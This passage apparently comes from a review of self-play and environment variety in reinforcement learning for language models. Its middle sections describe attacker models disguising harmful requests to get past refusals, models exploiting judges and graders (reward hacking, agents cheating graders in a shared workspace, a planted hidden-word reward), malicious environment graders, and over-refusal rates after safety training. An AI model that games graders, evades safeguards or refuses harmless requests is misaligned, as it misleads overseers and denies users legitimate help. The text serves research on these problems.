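Variety helped in all three experiments that isolate it fairly well: the task-pool experiment, the comparison of many kitchens with one in Overcooked, and the comparison of more scenarios with fewer in driving. Warm-starting comes closest to isolating change, and change did harm there, but it involves labelled data rather than an agent that has to find its own rewards. The robot hand provides the best evidence that change can help a reinforcement learning agent, and the benefit it shows is faster learning.

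A cleaner experiment would record every task or range that an adaptive run uses, shuffle the record, and train a new agent on it for the same number of steps. Both agents would then meet the same tasks or ranges equally often, so if the adaptive run still produced the more robust agent, the order would explain the difference. A third agent could train briefly on easy tasks before the shuffled record, to test whether order matters only until the agent starts earning rewards.

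## Language models trained by playing against themselves

Self-play also works with text instead of board moves. A language model is a neural network that continues text one word, or part of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text it receives is the observation, its reply is the action, and a score for the reply is the reward. In self-play, the same model takes two roles. It may play both sides of a card game, attack and defend its own safeguards, or set problems and solve them.

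The term "self-play" has also been used more loosely. *SPADE* (2026) lists earlier methods in which a model learned to tell its own replies from human ones, or graded its own replies. Unlike later methods, neither gives the model an opponent with a different aim.

### One training step

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three small zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which two players trade five resources they value differently.

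On each turn, the program prompts the model with a description of the position in words and which player it is. The model writes out its reasoning, then a move. The program carries out the move and prompts the same model to play the other side. When the game ends, the game's code gives 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw, so no person or second model has to judge the play.

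The turns of both players then update the same weights. One seat often has an advantage, such as moving first, and the model shouldn't get credit for that. The program therefore keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each role in each game, and compares the latest result $R$ with it:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Training makes this player's replies more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4. If the first player wins the next game, its average rises to 0.43 and its $A$ is 0.57. If it loses, its average falls to 0.33 and its $A$ is −1.33, while the second player's $A$ is 1.33. An upset therefore changes the model more than twice as much as an expected result.

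Without these separate averages, the model's reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it wrote little more than its move, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Liu, Yu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse".

### Self-play or a fixed opponent

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. They then measured its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve games.

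| Training on Kuhn poker | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Against Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |
| Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Self-play | 43.4 |

The model did learn to beat Gemini, winning none of its games after 16 training steps and 62.5% after 384. The researchers conclude that it was exploiting fixed patterns in Gemini's play, whereas the model trained by self-play kept learning. Their evidence is that the self-play model always won about half its games against a slightly older copy of itself, but a model that had stopped improving would also do so.

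The model scored much higher after self-play than after training against a fixed opponent, but the fixed opponents may have been too strong at first for it to learn much from its losses. Each fixed-opponent run also used only one opponent, so the results do not show whether training against a varied pool of fixed opponents would have worked as well as self-play.

Training on all three games raised the average to 44.5, and repeat runs varied by only about half a point. A model trained to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model reached 39.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems reached 46.0, so the games were almost as useful as training on mathematics directly.

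The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Three base models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. Three models already tuned to follow instructions or trained on reasoning gained only 1.4 to 2 points. Some of what the base models learned from the games may therefore be what they would have learned from ordinary tuning.

### Held-out games, but no adversary

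A higher average score on mathematics tests doesn't show that a model is robust to an adversary. The questions don't change in response to the model, so its average can rise while it keeps weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues came closer to testing robustness by using larger versions of the three games. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the self-play model had not played against in training.

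| Game | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker with five cards | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation with eight resources | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

The self-play model was clearly better than the imitator in all three. But it had won 54.3% of its games on the familiar 3-by-3 board, which means that much of its skill at tic-tac-toe did not carry over to the larger board.

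The self-play model also did well in three unfamiliar games. It won 99.8% of games of Pig, in which players risk their points on further rolls of a die, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. Over all six games, the self-play model averaged 59.5% and the instruction-tuned model 57.6%.

Gemini was an unfamiliar opponent, but it was not trained to find the model's weaknesses, and the researchers did not train an adversary to do so. Kuhn poker would be a good first game for such a test, because a single hand is small enough to calculate the best reply to an estimate of the model's strategy.

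### More games and other base models

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the SPIRAL recipe on four models and tested whether more games would help. They had GPT-5 write 26 new games inside fixed templates. Its code could decide which moves were legal and who had won, but it could not change how the program assigned rewards or hid information. A different model then wrote its own version of each game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever gave different results. Changes to rules, board sizes and notation expanded the collection to 336 variants.

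Each model first imitated a larger model's play, including its written reasoning, then trained by self-play. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests, so they are not comparable with the SPIRAL scores above.

| Model | Start | Imitation, three games | Then self-play | Imitation, many games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
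| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

The three-game recipe did not improve Mistral-Nemo. Imitating the larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems raised Mistral-Nemo's score to 53.7, so the model could improve, but not much through these games. On the other three models, imitation produced most of the gain and self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Self-play had less room to help here than in the original SPIRAL runs, which had no imitation stage. The scores come from selected points in training, and that selection may explain the smallest gains.

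Training on more families of games helped even before self-play began. With the amount of imitation data held constant, going from 4 families to 23 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 59.1 to 63.5, with the largest increase between 4 and 8. The recorded games did not change during training, so this gain comes from variety.

The variety of games also helped keep self-play informative, because a model learns nothing from the result when every sensible move leads to a draw. On the three original games, the share of draws rose from roughly 10% to between 25% and 31% as the models learned to stop each other from winning. On the larger collection, it stayed at 15% or below.

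But training on more games required changing the learning algorithm. The models now played each game so rarely that SPIRAL's separate running averages became unreliable, and two models got slightly worse during self-play. Li and colleagues replaced these averages with estimates that pool results from similar games. The last column of the table shows results from this version.

Another test measured playing strength on 54 held-out variants in best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model trained on many games won 42.5% of series, and the model trained on three games won 33.5%. Before self-play, the figures were 39.7% and 26.7%, so the lead came from the imitation stage, and self-play narrowed it from 13 points to 9. The model trained on many games also had an advantage in this test because it had practised other variants of the same games. As with SPIRAL, nobody trained an adversary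 against either model.

### An attacker and a defender in one model

Safety training gives the model an opponent that looks for weaknesses. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get around this by rewording the request. Companies usually respond by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them, which leaves it exposed to new ones.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a given request, trying to disguise the harm if the request is harmful or to make it look suspicious if it is harmless. The defender then replies. Each role can reason before it writes, but the other sees only the finished message.

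A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains for a safe reply and loses for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses for doing the opposite. If each part is worth 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
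|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refused everything would therefore miss points whenever the request was harmless. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping the original intent, so it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Training in either role updates the same weights, as in SPIRAL.

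The researchers prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every request safely. Suppose a refusal always scores 0, and some request would draw a harmful reply with a negative score. The attacker would send that request every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be in equilibrium. But the theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the judge rates as safe.

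### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with training only the defender on a fixed collection of attacks, to test whether the attacker needs to learn. They also trained both versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on replies from before either kind of training, to preserve general conversational ability.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
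|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Defender only | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

Self-play reduced harmful answers more than defender-only training did on both tests, but led to a few more needless refusals. On a third set of attacks, the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4% for defender-only training and 10.6% for self-play. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, although the test uses disguised versions of such requests.

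The self-play attacks changed over time and were more varied than the fixed collection, so this comparison doesn't show which property helped. Training a new defender on the same attacks in shuffled order would help separate their effects.

Llama 3.1 had a much greater problem with needless refusals. When it trained by self-play without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. The full method, which added private reasoning and practice on earlier replies, raised this to 93.6%, still below the original 98.4%. Its score for general conversation also fell, from 24.7 to 21.4, while the Qwen models' scores held steady or rose.

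The researchers also used three automated methods that adjust their attacks to the model being tested. The strongest method, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded in 76% to 88% of cases against the three Qwen models before self-play and 62% to 80% after it. The two methods that use a single message succeeded in 17% to 55.5% of cases before self-play and 10.5% to 45.2% after it. The training helped, but these models are far from the equilibrium in the theorem. None of the methods used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, which is the kind of test that Go programs kept failing after each new defence.

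### Attacks that become too similar

Training the attacker alongside the defender kept its attacks varied. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same general tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defender's changes seem to have produced this variety, since a tactic stops working once the defender learns to resist it.

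However, a learning defender does not always prevent this narrowing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained separate attacker and defender models in alternation. They used group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training produced strong attacks that also worked on other models, and defenders whose safety was competitive with earlier methods. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent remedies did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that this loss of variety may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. They trained openly available Qwen models, so the study does not show that Microsoft trains its own products this way.

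Other designs differ on whether the two roles share weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models and rewards that need not be exact opposites. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses one model for both roles and converts a judge's 1-to-5 score into opposing rewards. The systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which choice keeps attacks more varied.

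### Deceiving the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it might switch to a language the judge handles badly. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against this by giving the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request come from a non-Latin alphabet. They also give the attacker no credit if the formatting of its prompt suggests that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it.

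Liu, Jiang and colleagues address this concern about their results with three kinds of evidence. When they trained a model with a different judge and tested it with WildGuard, it did better on eight of eleven safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. The adaptive attacks used still other judges, and several tests relied on labels fixed in advance. This evidence makes it unlikely that the defender had merely learned WildGuard's quirks, but it can't rule out mistakes that all these judges share.

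### Models that set their own problems

A model can also write its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model alternates between proposing programming problems and solving them. For example, it might write a short program and an input, then later have to predict the output. Before adding a problem to the training pool, the system runs the program to check that it works, is safe, and always gives the same output. Running it also supplies the correct answer.

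In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this check matters in a similar system. The proposer earned more reward when the solver failed. The solver earned reward either for predicting the correct output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem. Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly on a held-out test.

| Check on proposed tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy after training |
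|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | 71% |
| On | Agreement | 67% |
| Off | Correct output | Under 1% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% |

Under the agreement reward, the solver makes 16 attempts, and each earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts give the same wrong answer and 4 give the right one, each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each right one earns 0.25, so training pushes the solver further towards the wrong answer. Without the check, the solver reached almost perfect agreement within about 200 steps while getting almost everything wrong.

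Rewarding correct outputs failed for a different reason. Without the check, the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had no reliable answer to learn. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every program has one result. This failure disappeared, but the agreement reward still made the solver worse.

The check worked with every reward tested, though only on programming problems that a computer can verify. It also has to be strict, because letting through 5% of the tasks that failed it widened the gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. Accuracy on the held-out test collapsed only when much more got through, so a team watching that test alone would have missed the early warning from the widening gap.

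### Problems that stop changing

Even valid tasks can become repetitive. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's outputs became more predictable during Absolute Zero training, but stayed more varied when the proposer was frozen and only the solver kept learning. The paper's likely explanation is that training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same weights. Training the proposer as well therefore seems to have reduced variety, the opposite of what happened to the attacker in safety training.

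R-Zero, a later system, extends the method to reasoning questions in ordinary language. It has no program to run, so the proposer's reward depends on how well the solver's attempts agree. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that its proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity do not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) also attributes the collapse of such systems to misleading diversity. Its remedy includes a penalty that uses a memory of earlier questions and a measure of variety based on the skills the questions require.

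The problem is greater for tasks such as creative writing, which have no success rate to show whether they are too easy or too hard. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that proposers may then alternate between trivial and impossible tasks, and favour familiar tasks over rare but demanding ones. Open-ended conversation has a similar problem. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), when copies of a language model talk to each other for many turns, they drift into the same kinds of exchange whatever the starting topic.

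## Language-model agents: training environments contributed by a community

When a language model writes its own training tasks, they tend to become repetitive. Tasks written by many people might stay more varied, and several open projects now collect them. Many of these tasks are for training agents, which are language models that act over many steps by searching the web, editing files or using other software.

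### A booking task and its grader

An environment for such an agent needs a task, tools to act with, a state that the agent's actions change, and a grader that turns the outcome into a reward. *General Agent* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that develops open-source training software, gives a simple example. The state is a database of a day spa's services, therapists and appointments. A customer, Sarah, asks for a Swedish massage with any available therapist. The agent can list the services, list the therapists and book an appointment. The grader checks the database and gives a reward of 1 if Sarah has an appointment for that massage and 0 otherwise.

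Before accepting a task, a program checks that the grader gives 0 for the untouched database and 1 after a reference solution. This catches broken tasks but not every mistake. The spa grader stops at the first matching appointment, so an agent that booked Sarah with two therapists would also score 1.

Harder versions add more data and more conditions. In the hardest, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure, among other conditions. GLM-5.1, a strong open model, succeeded in only 22% of attempts. When it failed, it usually booked the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure.

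### Who contributes and who checks

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public registry where anyone can publish an environment. A contributor packages the tasks, the code that runs the agent through them, and the reward functions as a Python module that others can install. According to the company's site, *Own Your Intelligence*, the hub now has more than 2,500 community environments.

The company also pays for environments it wants. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) lists payments of $100 to $500 for small jobs open to anyone, and $1,000 to over $5,000 for harder ones assigned to approved applicants. Applicants who rebuild an established benchmark must reproduce its known scores for a selection of models. By then the Hub had over 400 environments, and the company counted more than 80 reviewed implementations.

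OpenEnv is a shared format for environments rather than a single company's registry. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), a committee that includes Meta-PyTorch, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face now coordinates it. Contributors write a few standard commands, such as those that start an episode or take a step, then publish the environment on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* explains that people can then try the environment by hand and inspect its tools before training on it. Faults are easier to find when people do these checks.

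*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of competitive text games designed so that people can easily add games, play against models and train models on the games.

### What INTELLECT-3 shows about contributed environments

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained on environments from the Hub. The researchers started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base and first trained it to imitate about 217 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of examples, including reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. They then did a second, smaller round of imitation training that focused on tool use.

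The model then went through reinforcement learning on seven environments. Four covered mathematics (21,200 problems), programming (8,600 problems), science (29,300 questions) and logic (11,600 puzzles of 29 kinds). A fifth had 2,200 questions that required web research, and in the last two the agent had to fix faults in real software. The table compares the trained model with GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model.

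| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 90.8 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general science and technology) | 81.9 | 73.9 |

Both models started from the same base model, so it can't explain the lead. But Prime Intellect and Z.ai trained it further with different examples and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the environments. Some of the gaps are also small. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so six points is about two problems, and a difference of 1.1 points on GPQA's 198 questions could easily be due to chance.

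Scores generally rose during reinforcement learning and had not levelled off when training ended, so this stage probably added to what the model had learned by imitation. Senghaas and colleagues did not train the same model for equally long on fewer environments, so their results don't show how much the variety of environments mattered.

INTELLECT-3 is even weaker evidence about community contributions. Prime Intellect published all seven environments itself, although it built most of them from datasets released by other groups. Examples from other Hub environments were used only in the second round of imitation. According to the report, the model used "only a small slice" of the more than 500 environments then available. The report also gives no results on tests of web research or software repair, the two areas where the model had learned to act over many steps.

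### From one environment to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of the number of environments. They wrote 400 environments themselves, covering tasks such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each environment has one program that can generate unlimited problems and another that checks the answers. The model must work out each answer without running code.

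The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with identical settings. Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones. They did this with four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had received different amounts of earlier training. Training on more environments raised all four models' accuracy on the 50 held-out ones.

This is good evidence that variety helps. Even a single environment never runs out of new problems, so the larger collections gained from having more kinds of problem. But the researchers used only one collection of each size, and the result for a single environment may depend heavily on which one they chose. The held-out environments also came from the same team and are probably more alike than environments from 50 independent contributors would be.

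They then trained a saturated model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours. Its average score on six ordinary reasoning tests rose by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The gain therefore came from the new environments and their adaptive difficulty rather than from extra training. But the model had already trained heavily on its old dataset of 136,000 problems, so a much smaller set of fresh problems might also have helped.

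In a separate comparison, the researchers trained another model on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, keeping the training otherwise identical. The model trained on the environments averaged about two points higher on the same tests, with most of the advantage outside competition mathematics.

### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

The environments in RLVE also adjust their difficulty to the model. Each starts at level 0 and draws problems evenly from a range of levels. When the model solves at least 90% of problems at the hardest level in the range, the program adds the next level. Once the range reaches a set width, each new level replaces the easiest one. With a width of four, a model that has just mastered level 6 would train on levels 4 to 7.

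The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. Suppose each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5 but 8% when $p = 0.99$. Sampling for learnability favours mazes of medium difficulty for much the same reason.

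Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges, first on sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered all the problems and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, too many problems were unsuitable and it learned more slowly. They then trained four models on all 256 environments. After 400 steps, the hardest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covers all these levels, but every model did worse with it than with adaptive difficulty.

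The fixed range had at least as much variety as the adaptive run, so the advantage came from adapting the difficulty. But as in XLand, much of the gain may come from leaving out unsuitable problems rather than from the order of the rest. In an environment where the model had reached only level 3, 81% of the problems in the fixed range would be harder than any in the adaptive run.

### Mixed results from 2026

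*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems in four environments with training on 25,000 real contest problems. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. The paper attributes this to the number of environments, but the two sets also differed in where the problems came from and what the model had to do.

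Other studies found weaker transfer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time, including a web shop, a simulated household and a Minecraft-style crafting game, then tested them in the others. The agents improved less in unfamiliar environments than in the one they trained in, and sometimes got worse. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports only limited gains on Tau-Bench, a test in which agents must follow complicated rules. Training models to imitate recorded solutions from its synthetic environments reliably helped, but the benefit of reinforcement learning depended more on the model. The paper suggests that noisy rewards mislead small models more easily.

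The kind of environment may matter as much as the number. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents better preserved their performance in other areas when their training environments gave them more information to process and required longer plans. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, prepared agents well even for a simulated science laboratory. The paper calls its evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because it covers few environments.

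The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for abstract logic, since training on it brought little benefit elsewhere. It also describes models that got worse at easier tasks after training on harder ones. RLVE is more convincing on this point because it held the training settings fixed, but its held-out environments are also mostly self-contained puzzles. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Echoverse*, argue that now that environments can be generated in bulk, the bottleneck is what each one contains. They attribute the gains partly to how deeply an environment simulates an application and whether it targets something the agent gets wrong.

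### Graders that reward the wrong thing

Adding variety through contributed environments usually means relying on graders written by more people. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes checks on open collections of software tasks. For each task, the company ran the grader on the unchanged software, which should fail, and on the software with the reference fix, which should pass. Some tasks counted as solved with the software unchanged. Others failed because of broken software, unreliable tests or a dependence on the network.

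| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

A grader can pass both checks and still be flawed. A test may require the exact wording of an error message, and so reject an equally good fix that words it differently. Checking that the reference fix passes can't reveal this problem, because that fix uses the required wording. A grader can also reward cheating. Prime Intellect has seen agents in its own training runs exploit graders that shared their workspace. It now hides the grading material until the agent has finished, but describes this as mitigation and plans to move grading to a separate workspace.

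Grading errors can reduce how much a model improves in training. *PRIME* (2026) trained models with five automatic graders of varying accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% before training, 40.7% after training with one specialized grader, and 47.1% with the most accurate of the five. A grader's accuracy closely predicted the trained model's score ($R^2 = 0.92$), although five graders is a small sample.

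Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studied how quickly a model finds a flaw by planting one. The grader secretly rewarded a particular word in addition to grading the intended task:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,\text{task score} + w\,\text{word present}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the hidden reward, and the last term is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise. The model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and its instructions did not include the word.

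| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The experiment doesn't quite support the company's conclusion that no flaw is rare enough to be safe. A run this short would probably never produce a trick that occurs once in a million responses, so the model couldn't learn it. Longer training and larger models would find more such tricks.

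The difficulty of the intended task also mattered. In another set of runs, the grader secretly rewarded the word "silver" while the model tried to follow a list of writing rules. The word appeared in half of the model's responses after 38 steps when credit required satisfying every rule, after 58 steps with partial credit, and after 77 steps with partial credit and an easier list. A model that can still improve at the real task is less likely to drift towards the hidden reward, so adapting difficulty may reduce cheating as well as speed up learning. However, these are small experiments on an artificial flaw.

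### Copies, test questions and harmful code

The number of environments can exaggerate their variety. *AutoHarness* (2026) lists 145 TextArena games, but nine are versions of the number puzzle 2048 and four are versions of Battleship. Variants can still be useful for training, but if an agent masters eight versions of 2048, its success on the ninth is little evidence of general skill.

Prime Intellect's catalogue of about 365,000 agent tasks has a similar problem. Around 198,000 involve software engineering, and 83,519 of those come from SWE-smith, a collection made by inserting faults into working programs. WideSeek, a search collection, has three sets of about 20,000 questions each, but only 44,632 of the questions are distinct. Sampling tasks uniformly from the catalogue would therefore favour a few large collections. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes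 adding tasks under fixed rules from adding environments with different rules. Most of this catalogue's size comes from adding tasks.

The catalogue also lists benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 alongside training tasks, so a team that trains on everything in it would be training on its own tests. Removing identical tasks is not enough, because a training task may use the same program, or even the same bug, as a test. Setting aside whole environments for testing, as Zeng and colleagues did, is safer, provided no close variants of them remain in training.

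A contributor could also do harm deliberately. Environments on the Hub are software packages, so installing one means running a stranger's code. A malicious grader could reward a hidden behaviour, much as the planted words did, while the model's scores on the stated task looked normal. A test that runs the reference solution would not reveal the hidden reward. Teams can limit these risks by isolating the code, reading it before use and using only the version they reviewed.

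### Turning users' requests into environments

People also provide training material when they use a deployed model. Prime Intellect sells a service that records the requests a model handles, looks for failures, and turns them into environments with graders. The customer then trains the model on these environments, compares it with the previous version, and releases it, which starts the next round.

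Failures on real requests can direct new training to the model's weaknesses. But a conversation rarely includes a correct answer, so someone still has to decide what a good response would have been and write a grader for it.

There is little evidence that this works. The company reports that training on 2,500 business tasks raised an Nvidia model's score on a test of office automation from 34.0% to 57.7%. However, it describes the tasks as built by the two companies, not as failures taken from users' conversations. It also gives no comparison with the same amount of training on other tasks.

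Users' requests should resemble a product's future requests more closely than invented tasks do, but they may be a poor guide to what new users will ask. People who give up on a product leave few records, and those who stay learn to phrase requests in ways the model handles well. The Pokémon archive is similarly biased towards enthusiasts. A company could measure the difference by training on one group's requests and testing on requests from people who had never used the model, but Prime Intellect reports no such test.

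### A growing catalogue and a fixed training set

The Hub has grown from over 400 environments in October 2025 to more than 2,500, but models aren't automatically trained on the new ones. The team training a model chooses a set of environments, usually before the run starts. During the run, most of the change in what the model trains on comes from how the training program selects problems. INTELLECT-3's training stopped reusing problems once the model solved them in every attempt, and RLVE keeps raising the difficulty.

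Some collections keep growing from outside activity. SWE-rebench V2, for example, continually turns recent changes to public software into tasks, so its tasks reflect what programmers are working on. But those programmers are not responding to the agent, unlike an opponent that learns from the agent's mistakes.

Prime Intellect's own *General Agent* collection shows why a fixed set of tasks may not be enough. Before training began, one model wrote its 4,504 tasks while another, GPT-5-mini, attempted them, and the program kept those of suitable difficulty. GPT-5-mini solves about 25% of the hardest tasks, but GLM-5.1 solves 79%, so it has less to learn from them. The company plans to write harder tasks for stronger models and eventually to train the task writer and the solver together.
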